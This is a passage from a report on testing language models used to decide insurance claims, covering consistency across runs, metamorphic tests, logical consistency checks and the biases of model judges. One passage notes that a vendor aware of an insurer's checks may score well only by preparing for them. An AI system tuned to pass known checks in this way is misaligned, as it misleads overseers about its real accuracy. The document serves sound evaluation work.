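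A model can also answer consistently when the decision is difficult. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) put clinical dilemmas to 12 models, ten times each, and to a panel of 25 physicians. Eleven of the models typically gave the same recommendation all ten times, while the physicians' typical disagreement was equivalent to a split of about 72 to 28. How much a model's answers varied had little to do with how much the physicians disagreed, so an insurer can't assume that a claim is easy because a model answers it consistently.

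Making the software repeatable does not remove the underlying uncertainty. Suzuki's system gave identical results every time on one type of graphics chip, but moving it to another type changed 30 of the 650 labels that had identical inputs. Each type of chip gave the same answer every time on those 30, yet at least one of the two answers was wrong.

The insurer could run each claim five times and take the majority decision, which would reduce disagreement. This helps when the model is usually right. If it is right 80% of the time on a claim, the majority is right 94% of the time. If it is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, so voting makes the decisions more consistent but less accurate.

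Another option is to send a specialist every claim on which two runs disagree. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) partly supports this. It tested four models as agents, which worked through each question in steps and used tools. All four were right more often on questions where their steps varied less between runs. But on the 36 hardest of the 200 questions, the pattern reversed for three of the four models. Sending disagreements to a specialist would catch many borderline claims but miss every claim that the model gets wrong in both runs.

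### Succeeding every time

Some decisions are made repeatedly, as when the insurer uses the model to check each month whether a claimant is still entitled to benefit. The model then has to be right twelve times a year for each claimant. If it is right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, only 78% of claimants will go the whole year without a mistake (0.98 to the power of 12).

Researchers call the chance that all k runs succeed pass^k. Unlike the disagreement rate, it requires knowing the right answers. If a model gets a case right in c of n runs, the standard estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

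C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With nine successes in ten runs, the estimate for three runs is 84/120, or 70%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) credits this estimator to Yao and colleagues, who introduced the measure with τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test.

*ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that raising the average success rate to the power of k can replace repeated runs only if the runs are independent, which they often aren't. The cases must also be equally hard. Suppose two models are both right 90% of the time. One has a 90% chance of being right on each claim, so its chance of being right eight times in a row is 43%. The other is always right on nine claims in ten and always wrong on the tenth, so it is right eight times in a row on 90% of claims. The second model scores far higher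 on this measure, but repeating its claims will never reveal an error.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that in the original τ-bench results, GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed 61% of retail tasks on one attempt and 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, it would have completed only about 2% on all eight, so it must have been very reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

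Newer agents' results still vary a lot when they repeat hard tasks. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted planning and optimisation problems three times each. It solved 56% of the easy problems at least once but only 22% every time. For hard problems, the figures were 32% and 3%. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), which asks agents to reconstruct circuits, GPT-6 Astra's scores on the same task differed between two trials by an average of 11 to 15 percentage points, depending on how much help it received. But a stronger model can be much more consistent. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), where agents looked for the causes of faults, the model Luna was inconsistent on 32% to 36% of cases, solving them in some of its three attempts but not all. The stronger model, Sol, was inconsistent on 7% to 8%.

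Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked for a trend in consistency over time. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 26 tasks from τ-bench and 165 from GAIA, a test of general research and file handling. Each model ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. Their consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. It is 1 when a model always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time. The score expands to 1 − 4p(1 − p), and two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so the score is one minus twice the disagreement rate, apart from a correction for the small number of runs.

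Consistency remained low across all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can attempt a task in more ways, which makes their results vary more. Their overall reliability score, which also covers robustness to changed inputs and the ability to predict when an answer is likely to be wrong, improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose considerably. The study used only two sets of tasks, which is a narrow basis for a general claim, and most insurance decisions need fewer steps. Still, it shows that an insurer should measure consistency again after an upgrade, even if the new model is more accurate.

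### Changing what should not matter

Two real claims are never identical, so the insurer also needs to know whether irrelevant differences change the model's decision. Staff can reword the claimant's statement, reorder the documents, change the date format, or change the claimant's sex, then check that the decision stays the same. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing and have long used it to test programs whose correct output is hard to work out.

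To judge whether changing a detail affects the model's decisions, evaluators need to know how often the decisions change when the same case is run again. If decisions change on 12% of claims when nothing is altered, and on 13% when staff swap the claimant's sex, the swap has had little visible effect. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, made this comparison. It ran 500 cases twice through Gemini 3 Flash, and the decisions differed in two of the 499 valid pairs, or 0.4%. Under one way of prompting, swapping the patient's gender changed 0.5% of the same model's decisions, hardly more than repeating the cases did. The two figures came from different hosting services, so the comparison is approximate.

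The direction of the changes can also be evidence of bias. Suppose that swapping the claimant's sex changes 65 of 500 decisions. If the changes are only noise, about half should favour men, usually between 25 and 40. If 45 favour men, the insurer has good evidence of bias, even though the overall rate of change looks normal.

Averages can conceal such changes. Rabanser and colleagues tested the effect of wording by writing five paraphrases of each task and dividing the model's accuracy on the paraphrases by its accuracy on the original. That ratio would still be 1 if rewording turned ten right decisions wrong and ten wrong decisions right. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, a small model, Qwen-3.5-4B, changed 15 of 90 labels when the researchers altered the form of the request, and nine of those changes were corrections. The insurer should therefore compare decisions claim by claim.

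Rabanser and colleagues found that sensitivity to wording varied substantially between models, even on their forgiving measure. Most models handled renamed data fields, new date formats and failing tools well, though the researchers had expected these to be harder.

Irrelevant emotional content appears to have little effect on recent models' decisions. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) added such content to medical, financial and academic decisions and compared the results across eight models. In the nine scenarios, the average shift ranged from −3.1 to +0.4 percentage points, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. However, these decisions followed explicit rules. Emotion could matter much more in a disability claim that depends on whether a specialist believes a description of pain.

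A few random changes may also miss the sensitive part of a file. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested a small language model that predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. When they reworded a randomly chosen fact, the prediction flipped only if the model was already close to 50%. They then used the model's internal workings to find the fact it weighted most and reworded that one, which flipped half of the model's predictions of no violation. An insurer that rents a model usually can't see inside it, but its staff can reword the passages that a specialist would consider decisive.

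Each change also has to be irrelevant to the decision. Language models wrote the paraphrases in both studies, and a paraphrase can alter the meaning, as it would if "has difficulty lifting" replaced "cannot lift heavy objects". Fluri and colleagues checked theirs by hand but warned that they might have missed some changes in meaning.

### Changing what should matter

A model that pays every claim passes all the tests so far, because its decision never changes between runs or with wording, format or sex. The insurer also needs to test changes that should alter the decision, such as moving the start of an illness to after the policy expired. The paired claims described earlier can supply these.

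Staff can learn more by weakening the evidence for one valid claim in small steps. They could first remove the second medical opinion, then add a gap in the treatment record, then add a report that the claimant was working. At some point the model should switch from paying the claim to referring it, and it should not switch back. If it refers the claim only at the last step, it is probably too lenient. Specialists can say where they would have switched, which is easier than estimating the exact chance that a claim is invalid.

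### Checking decisions against one another

The strictest tests compare answers to separate questions. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the World Cup at 50%. To be consistent, it must put Argentina's chance of getting past the group stage at 50% or more, since no team can win the tournament without doing so. If it gives 40%, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although nobody can yet tell which.

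A consistency check pairs a relation between inputs with a relation that must then hold between the correct answers. If the model's answers violate the second relation, at least one of them is wrong, but a model can pass any number of checks and still make errors.

The first test used chess, where programs play far better than any human. The engine Leela Chess Zero scores a position from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns doesn't change who is winning, but across 200,000 such positions Leela's score changed by more than 0.05 in 20% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Deliberately looking for positions that Leela scores inconsistently turned up as many as nine times more serious failures than random sampling.

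Leela is superhuman and still fails consistency checks, so a model can fail a check and still be strong overall. The failure shows that even a very strong model can be badly wrong about a particular case. Strong overall performance is therefore little reassurance to an insurer, since each claimant has only one case.

To test forecasts, Fluri and colleagues wrote 380 questions about events such as sports records and elections, with several variants of each. They scored violations of consistency from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong. GPT-4 had strong violations on 11% of the pairs that asked whether an event would happen and whether it would not, 12.5% of the paraphrased questions, and 16% of the questions about quantities that can only move one way, such as the number of people who have climbed Everest. The rate was 59% on questions testing Bayes' rule, which links the chance of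 A given B to the chance of B given A. Random variation between answers to identical questions could explain less than a fifth of the strong violations on paraphrases.

The legal test is closest to the insurer's problem. The team asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 real defendants, then created ten versions of each with a better or worse criminal record. For 78 defendants, or 5%, the model denied bail but granted it to the same person with a worse record. At least one decision in each of these contradictions must be wrong, so at least 78 of the model's 17,160 decisions were errors. That is under 0.5%, but the true error rate could be far higher.

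These models are obsolete, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the insurer can reuse the method. For example, a further medical report that confirms the disability should never change the model's decision from payment to referral. The insurer can also prompt the model separately to estimate the chance that a claim is invalid. If the estimate is 20% but the model decides to pay, that decision is inconsistent with the 8% break-even point. Staff need to choose rules that have no exceptions. "A longer absence from work means a stronger claim" is unsuitable because the claimant may have been away for another reason.

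### Whether coherent forecasters are more accurate

A model that contradicts itself less might also be right more often. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested this with forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known, all about events after the models' training data ended. They built forecasters from eight models and measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

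One measure of a forecaster's inconsistency is the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting against it under a standard set of market rules. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election, and will buy or sell bets at those prices. For each party, a trader could sell it a bet that pays $1 if that party wins. The trader would collect $1.20 in total and pay out at most $1, making a profit whoever wins. This measure puts different kinds of contradiction on one scale and barely penalises tiny ones.

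The correlations below are between forecasters' inconsistency and their Brier scores. A value near 1 means that the more inconsistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Check | Questions from forecasting websites | Questions written from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Same question in other words | 0.57 | 0.13 |
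| P(A or B) lies within its logical limits | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The check on conditional probabilities predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions. Other checks predicted it poorly, and on the news questions the forecasters that failed the "A or not A" check more often were, if anything, slightly more accurate. An insurer that tried only the simplest checks could therefore learn very little about accuracy.

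The combined result is also less impressive than it looks, because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so almost any test of general ability would also correlate with accuracy. Paleka and colleagues report that errors on a standard academic exam correlated with the Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38. Their combined measure did only a little better, at 0.62 and 0.49, although a second version, based on statistical noise, reached 0.85 and 0.66. These figures all come from a small group of related forecasters. They might help the insurer rank several models, but the insurer can't use them to work out one model's error rate from its consistency.

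Making a forecaster more consistent did not reliably make it more accurate. The team asked GPT-4o mini related questions and adjusted its answers to remove the contradictions. The adjusted answers did better on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks. Fluri and colleagues had seen something similar when they prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Strong violations of the "A or not A" check fell from 11% to 3%, but strong violations of the paraphrase check rose from 12.5% to 17%. A forecaster can also pass several of the checks by answering 50% to every question. If a vendor knows which checks the insurer uses, a good score may show only that the vendor has prepared for them.

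### How closely choices follow expected value

Checks on probabilities don't cover the step from belief to decision. Helzner measures that step with a number called sensitivity, written α. It describes how reliably a decision maker picks the option with the highest expected utility, meaning the average value of an option's possible results weighted by how likely the decision maker thinks they are. With two options whose expected utilities differ by g, the chance of choosing the better one is

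1 / (1 + e^(−αg)),

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. The formula assumes a utility scale on which the worst possible result is 0 and the best is 1. If α is 0, the choice is a coin toss. As α grows, the better option wins almost every time. With α at 20, a decision maker picks the better option 88% of the time when the gap is 0.1, but only 60% of the time when it is 0.02. This suits the insurer's purposes, because confusing two nearly equal options costs little and confusing two very different ones costs a lot.

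Helzner tested the measure on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. In one task, the models chose which of two to four insurance claims to send for investigation. In the other, they chose between bets on balls drawn from urns, some with unclear odds. Each model made about 300 choices in each task at each of five temperatures. Higher temperatures make outputs more random, so one would expect α to fall.

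| | Change in α per unit of temperature (90% interval) | Probability that α falls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insurance claims | −24.6 (−52.4 to −6.7) | 99% |
| GPT-4o, urns | −38.4 (−72.1 to −10.0) | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, insurance claims | −2.9 (−42.9 to 30.8) | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, urns | −15.0 (−52.2 to 19.6) | 77% |

GPT-4o's sensitivity fell in both tasks as temperature rose. In the urn task, its estimated sensitivity fell from 110 at temperature 0 to 52 at temperature 1.5. For two options only 0.02 apart, that would lower the chance of picking the better one from 90% to 74%. The two tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not support an effect of temperature.

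Those two results don't show that temperature leaves Claude's choices unaffected, and Helzner calls both inconclusive. Helzner calculated that the insurance test could reliably detect only a change of about 36 or more per unit of temperature, so it would probably have missed an effect as large as GPT-4o's. Helzner also warns against using α to rank the two models' rationality. The conclusions for all four tests stayed the same when Helzner repeated the analysis with different starting assumptions about α.

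In both tasks, the model first wrote an assessment of each option and then chose between the assessments, so a fall in α could come from either step.

The main limitation for the insurer is that the method infers the model's beliefs from its choices without checking whether those beliefs are accurate. In the insurance task, the statistical model could assign almost any pattern of beliefs to the 30 claims. An AI model that believed most people who report back pain are pretending, and reliably sent their claims for investigation, could therefore get a high α.

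## How a language model judges outputs, and its known errors

A specialist who read those back-pain decisions would soon notice the unfair assumption, but the insurer can't pay specialists to read thousands of decisions. A language model judge can grade them much more cheaply. Its grades are useful only if bad decisions reliably score lower than good ones.

### One judgement, step by step

Suppose a warehouse worker claims benefit for a back injury. His policy pays once he has been unable to work for 90 days in a row. His doctor certifies that he has been unable to work since 3 March. Deep in the file, a physiotherapist's note dated 20 May mentions that he is back at the warehouse two mornings a week. On 10 June the insurer's model decides to pay. The insurer then sends a judge a prompt with five parts:

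| Part of the prompt | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | Grade a decision on a disability claim, using only the claim file and the policy |
| Case | The full claim file and the policy terms |
| Output to grade | "Pay. The claimant has been unable to work since 3 March, which exceeds the 90-day waiting period. His doctor's certificate confirms this." |
| Rubric | 5: all facts are correct and the explanation deals with any conflicting evidence. 3: the decision is defensible but the explanation leaves out something relevant. 1: the decision rests on a factual error. |
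| Form of reply | A short reason, then a score from 1 to 5 |

The judge gives a score of 4. Its stated reason is that the decision applies the correct waiting period, cites the doctor's certificate and is clearly explained. This is all true, but the score should be 1 because the claimant was already doing some work by 20 May (day 78). The model's main factual statement is therefore wrong, and a specialist should look at the claim.

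Each token a language model writes depends on the text before it, so a judge's stated reason can influence its score only if the reason comes first. In *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026), each judge wrote a justification before answering yes or no. Even in that order, the justification may not accurately describe what produced the answer.

The judge also needs the claim file. If the insurer saves money by sending only the model's explanation, the judge can check whether the explanation makes sense but not whether it is true.

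### Scores, comparisons and reference answers

The example uses single scoring, in which the judge grades one output at a time. This suits an insurer that wants to monitor individual decisions or require a minimum standard. The judge may not apply the middle levels of a 1-to-5 scale as the insurer intended, even though such a scale looks more informative than pass or fail. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) recommends pass or fail because it forces the people writing the rubric to state clear criteria and makes the judge easier to align with human graders.

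In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two outputs for the same case and picks the better one. This suits a choice between two models or two sets of instructions, since the judge doesn't need a fixed standard for what deserves a score of 4. But the result is only relative, so if both models wrongly pay the warehouse worker, the judge still picks one of them as better.

The judge can also score an output against a reference answer, such as a specialist's decision and reasons. If the reference mentions the physiotherapist's note, the judge doesn't have to find the note itself, only check whether the model's explanation addresses it. This method suits closed claims and test cases but is no use for most new claims, because a specialist would first have to decide each one. The judge may also mark down a sound decision because the model's reasoning differs from the specialist's, and it will repeat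 any mistake in the reference.

Some products released in 2026, called decision models, return a class and a probability instead of text. Examples are TypeSafe's Jev, Perplexity's Decider and OpenAI's Decisions. The medical multiple-choice test described earlier used models of this kind. Husain and Saha gave six decision models 100 logs from an apartment-leasing assistant, and each model returned the probability that a log contained an error, such as a failed booking. With a suitable threshold for flagging logs, three of the six could catch at least 80% of the errors, and at least 80% of the logs they flagged did contain one. The default threshold of 0.50 isn't always suitable, so an insurer would have to set its own using cases that experts have labelled.

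Decision models are fast and cheap to run, so they are well suited to screening every claim. Their main drawback is that a specialist can't tell from a score of 0.7 where in the file to look.

### The order of the answers

In a pairwise comparison, the judge processes both answers as one text, which can lead to the position bias described earlier. *Reliability without Validity* measured this bias by showing 21 judges the same pairs in both orders. With no bias, the first answer would win half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 0.2 percentage points of that, while Qwen 3 8B, a small model, chose the answer in its favoured position about 69% of the time. Larger and newer judges generally had less bias, but GPT-5.4 was 8 points from an even split.

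The same judge can favour the first answer on one task and the second on another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, it gave conflicting verdicts on 329 pairs when the order changed, and on 273 of those it chose the summary shown second both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4 points from an even split in *Reliability without Validity*, but in *BayesJudge* it chose the summary shown second both times on 794 pairs and the one shown first both times on a single pair. An insurer therefore can't rely on a published figure for its judge's order bias and has to measure it on claim decisions.

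The usual remedy for order bias is to run each comparison in both orders and call it a tie if the verdicts differ. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that this doubles the cost. It also leaves the hardest comparisons unresolved, because order bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). In *Reliability without Validity*, swapping the order changed the typical judge's verdict on 9% of general chat questions but on 17% of harder questions with objectively correct answers. Scoring each answer on its own avoids order bias.

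### Length and confident tone

A longer explanation gives the judge more sentences that match something in the rubric, whether or not they are relevant to the decision. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which some judges gave long answers high scores even when the researchers had paired them with unrelated questions.

Recent judges seem much less sensitive to length, at least when they compare two chat answers. For all 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity*, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 (0 means no relationship). According to the paper, this may not hold for other rubrics and tasks. An insurer can limit the effect of length by requiring explanations of a fixed length, but a difficult claim may need a longer one, and a judge may also mark down a short explanation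 that is correct.

Confident tone is harder to separate from the rest of an answer. The judge's input includes the model's argument for a decision but not the outcome, so a fluent argument for the wrong action may score well. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (Atkinson, 2026) reports an example from June 2026. Several systems recommended one of five actions, such as a call from a tutor or no action, for each of 800 Open University students at four dates during a course. Atkinson wrote a rule that defined the correct action using each student's marks, activity and final result.

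Three of the baseline systems used GPT-4o. One retrieved written summaries of students' records and chose the correct action 65% of the time on average. Another queried a database and averaged 56%, doing worse than the summary system at all four dates. A judge built with the evaluation tool DeepEval scored the database system at 0.756, the summary system at 0.697 and the third system at 0.710, so its highest baseline score went to the system with the worst decisions. All three recommended action far too often. On day 56, the correct choice under the rule was no action for 70% of students, and the systems' intervention rates were 28 to 44 percentage points too high. Atkinson concludes that the judge gave high scores to fluent arguments for unnecessary help.

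This is weak evidence for a general rule. Atkinson used one family of judge on one task, defined the correct actions himself, and runs the company that developed the competing system. The paper also contains two incompatible sets of results. Its main results table gives the third system a judge score of 0.899 and 90% accuracy on day 56, but a system that intervenes 44 percentage points too often must be wrong on at least 44% of students. Both sets put the first two systems in the same reversed order, so that part of the finding is firmer.

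Another result in the paper suggests that the judge's scores at least partly reflected decision quality. When Atkinson rewrote the first system's instructions to discourage unnecessary action, its accuracy rose to between 88% and 94% and its judge score to 0.92. The systems differed in format and content as well as tone, so the study can't show how much tone mattered.

The insurer could measure how tone affects the judge's scores by rewriting the same explanation in a confident and a hesitant tone and comparing the results. If the scores differ, the insurer can remove the explanation and give the judge only the decision and the claim file. The explanation then can't affect the score, but the judge also can't spot a false statement in it, such as that the warehouse worker had not worked since 3 March.

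### The judge's own text and familiar text

Language models used as judges may favour text that resembles what they would have written. Researchers measure this familiarity with perplexity, which is low when a model predicts each successive word easily. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour low-perplexity answers, so a judge's apparent preference for its own answers may partly be a preference for familiar text. A model that makes a medical mistake when writing an answer may also accept that mistake when judging one.

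Ansari and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen on 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written each one. For each answer, they took the average rank from the other seven models and subtracted the rank from the model that wrote it. If the others ranked an answer fourth on average and its own model ranked it third, the difference was +1. Because all eight models ranked the same answer, a model couldn't get a high figure just by writing better answers.

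The average difference was 1.22 places, with a 95% interval of 1.18 to 1.26, and all eight models favoured their own answers. The effect persisted when the researchers removed the rubric. It was about half as large in simulated doctor-patient consultations. Revealing the authors' names reduced the preference by 0.09 places, so hiding names is not a remedy.

Other studies find a less uniform pattern. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight of 20 models favoured their own output, nine marked it down and three showed no measurable bias either way. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that a judge may pick its own wrong answer simply because the question is hard. To test this, the researchers replaced that answer with another model's wrong answer. If the judge picked the replacement just as often, it was uncertain rather than biased towards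 itself. When they repeated four well-known studies with this control, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference originally measured.

Uncertainty could also inflate the figure of 1.22 places. A weak judge that ranks partly at random will tend to place its own weak answers nearer the middle than better judges would place them. But familiarity and uncertainty may not explain all self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared outputs that were similarly familiar to the judge, using a ratio in which 1 means no self-preference. Among the most familiar outputs, the ratio was 1.48 for programming tasks but only 1.03 for health questions.

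The usual remedy is to use a judge from a different developer, or a panel of several. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child-safety risks in models' answers, used a panel of three models to grade answers that included their own. It found no strong sign that individual judges favoured models from their own family, and its conclusions generally changed little with the grading method. A panel can still be inaccurate, though. The CAREBench panel's agreement with human graders had a kappa of only 0.50 with equal votes and 0.55 with weighted votes. Models from different developers may also have learned the same mistake from similar training data, in which case a majority vote will repeat it.

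### Missed errors

For the insurer, the judge's most serious error is passing a decision that rests on a false statement. In the warehouse worker's claim, the model's explanation is clear and consistent, and most of the file supports it. To catch the error, the judge has to find one sentence in the physiotherapist's note and recognise that it matters, which takes much of the skill needed to decide the claim.

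Many organisations' confidence in model judges goes back to MT-Bench, a set of general chat questions that Zheng and colleagues published in 2023. They reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences on more than 80% of comparisons. This showed that a model could stand in for people in judging which of two chat answers people would prefer.

A person can often tell which travel itinerary they prefer by reading both, but they can't make an expert decision, such as whether a disability claim is valid, from how well someone explains the claim. *Reliability without Validity* shows how much this difference matters by testing the same 21 judges on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, whose 350 items, including mathematics and programming problems, are labeled for objective correctness.

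| Judge | Agreement with experts' preferences (MT-Bench) | Agreement with correct answers (JudgeBench) | Kappa on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 96% | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 81% | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 67% | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 66% | 0.28 |

The four judges get almost the same results on MT-Bench, but two of them often fail to recognise the correct answer on JudgeBench. The best result is encouraging, and newer models may do better. The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning, which may have lowered some scores. But success on mathematics problems, which contain everything needed to solve them, may not carry over to a claim file with conflicting accounts of what someone can lift.

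Even on MT-Bench, percentage agreement overstates how closely the judges match human experts. It ranged from 79% to 85%, but kappa only from 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement can't explain the whole gap, since 85% agreement on an evenly balanced choice between two answers would give a kappa of 0.70. The percentages leave out pairs that the human experts called ties, and the kappas probably include them. An insurer would therefore want to know how a judge handles close cases before accepting a claim of "85% agreement".

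A more detailed rubric can help the judge catch errors it would otherwise miss. The insurer can ask whether the file contains any sign of work during the waiting period, rather than whether the facts are correct. That question points the judge towards the physiotherapist's note. But specialists have to think of each question in advance, and a list based on past mistakes won't cover a new kind of mistake.

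### Altering outputs to test a judge

The insurer can test a judge much as it tests the model, by altering the outputs that the judge grades. In March 2026, Dev, Sloan and colleagues published software for this in *Judge Reliability Harness*. The software uses language models to alter outputs, and people can accept, edit or reject the altered versions before the judge grades them. Alterations such as extra spaces, a paraphrase or added explanation should leave the verdict unchanged, while rewriting an acceptable answer so that it clearly breaks the rubric should reverse it.

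The team, from the research organisation RAND, tested GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Claude model as judges, using ten items from each of three collections. In FORTRESS and HarmBench, the judge decides whether an answer is harmful, and in PERSUADE, it marks school essays from 1 to 6. The table shows how often the judges gave the expected verdict or mark, averaged over the four models.

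| What the researchers did to the output | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated it unchanged | 83% | 68% | 38% |
| Changed its layout (three ways) | 73–83% | 50–62% | 35–53% |
| Paraphrased it | 58% | 72% | 60% |
| Made it longer | 65% | 77% | 43% |
| Reversed the correct verdict | 50% | 63% | Not tested |

The last row is the most worrying. On FORTRESS, when the correct verdict had changed, the four judges did no better on average than random guessing between two verdicts, which would be right half the time.

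Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes disrupt judges more than wording changes, but their results only partly support this. The percentages measure how often verdicts were correct, not how often they changed, so they have to be compared with the results for unchanged outputs. On PERSUADE, the judges gave the expected mark for only 38% of unchanged essays, so the low figures for altered layouts don't show that layout was the cause. Marks also had to match exactly, so a 4 instead of a 5 counted as a failure. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing reduced accuracy more than layout changes did. With only ten items per collection, small differences between judges or tests mean little.

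A fourth collection, AgentHarm, contains records of agents carrying out tasks in several steps. The researchers edited 16 records to add a violation of the rubric and another 16 to meet it. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each caught 14 of the 16 violations, while Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11. Gemini wrongly failed four of the 16 good records, and the others failed one each. Claude and Gemini were both 81% accurate overall, but for the insurer, Claude's errors would let more bad payments through, while Gemini's would create more unnecessary work for specialists.

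The insurer can use the same method without special software. Staff could delete the physiotherapist's note from the warehouse worker's file, which would make the decision to pay correct, and run the judge again. If the score is still 4, it does not depend on the decisive fact. Repeating this with a hundred claims and a different planted error in each would show which kinds of error the judge tends to miss.

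### Stable verdicts and unstable reasons

Shergadwala, who works at the business software company Workday, tested whether a judge's stability depends on the type of instruction it checks. Four models wrote 320 performance reviews and career statements for 80 invented employees. The same four models then judged every document 90 times at temperature zero, answering yes-or-no questions. Some questions were objective, such as whether a review had at most 200 words, and others were subjective, such as whether its tone was constructive.

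The verdicts hardly changed. Average agreement between repeated runs was 99.3% or higher for every type of question, and it was slightly higher for subjective questions than for objective ones. But the reasons often changed. Shergadwala grouped the justifications by similarity and measured how many of the 90 runs fell into the largest group:

| What the judge checked | Runs that gave the most common reason |
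|---|---|
| Word limit in a performance review | 19% |
| Word limit in a career statement | 30% |
| Whether a career statement was action-oriented | 35% |
| Whether a review avoided corporate jargon | 76% |
| Whether a review had at least two project examples | 96% |
| Whether a review contained a required phrase | 99% |

A judge can give the same verdict in two runs but base it on different evidence, which is clearest with word limits. It might count 185 words in one run and 192 in the next for the same document, and answer "yes" both times because both are under 200. At least one count is wrong, but the verdicts don't show this. The judges were much more stable when they could quote a specific phrase from the document as evidence.

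Reasons that change between runs are less troubling when the question is subjective. If a judge cites the word "lead" in one run and "transform" in another to show that a statement is action-oriented, both may be good examples, but Shergadwala's strict grouping counts them as different reasons. The study measured stability, not accuracy, and most of the documents probably met most of the requirements, which makes agreement easy. The models are also old, and two of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, date from 2024.

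Shergadwala recommends using ordinary software for anything it can check exactly and keeping judges for questions of meaning. In the warehouse worker's case, software can count the days between 3 March and 10 June and confirm that the policy was in force. The judge can look for evidence that he worked during that time, and the insurer can require the judge to quote the sentence it relies on. Software can confirm that the quoted sentence appears in the file, which guards against invented evidence, but it can't detect a relevant sentence that the judge failed to quote.

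## Checking a judge against expert labels and correcting its scores

Planted errors show which mistakes a judge tends to miss, but not how often it is wrong on ordinary claims. To measure that, the insurer needs a reference set of real decisions that its own experts have labelled acceptable or unacceptable. Comparing the judge's verdicts with these labels gives the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The insurer can then use them to correct the judge's pass rate on thousands of decisions that no expert has read.

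### Building the reference set

*AGO AI Quality Gate* requires its users to validate a judge in each new field before the judge's scores can influence a release. The reference set needs at least 30 cases for a rough check and 100 or more for real decisions. At least 30% of the outputs must be acceptable and at least 30% unacceptable, with some borderline cases included. Two people label every case independently and then settle their disagreements.

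The 30% rule matters because unacceptable decisions are usually rare. A random sample of 100 decisions might include only 10 unacceptable ones. If the judge rejects six of those, its measured specificity is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 31% to 83%. If there are 30 and the judge rejects 18, the interval still runs from 42% to 75%, so 100 cases is a bare minimum.

If the reference set has too few bad decisions, staff can look for more among, for example, payments that auditors later questioned, or have the experts label a larger random sample. They can't find them by searching the decisions that the judge has rejected, because those include only the bad decisions it catches, which would make its specificity look too high.

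The experts should also label without seeing the judge's verdicts, because seeing them makes people more likely to agree. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form showed the judge's verdict. In *Tiny Moves* (2026), two raters worked from exactly the same instructions as the judge and saw neither its labels nor each other's.

A second expert is worth the expense because a few wrong labels can make a good judge look poor. Suppose 100 of 1,000 decisions are unacceptable, and a single expert mislabels 5% of the acceptable decisions and 5% of the unacceptable ones. The expert will label 140 decisions unacceptable, but 45 of them are actually acceptable. A perfect judge would reject only the other 95 of those 140, so its measured specificity would be 68%.

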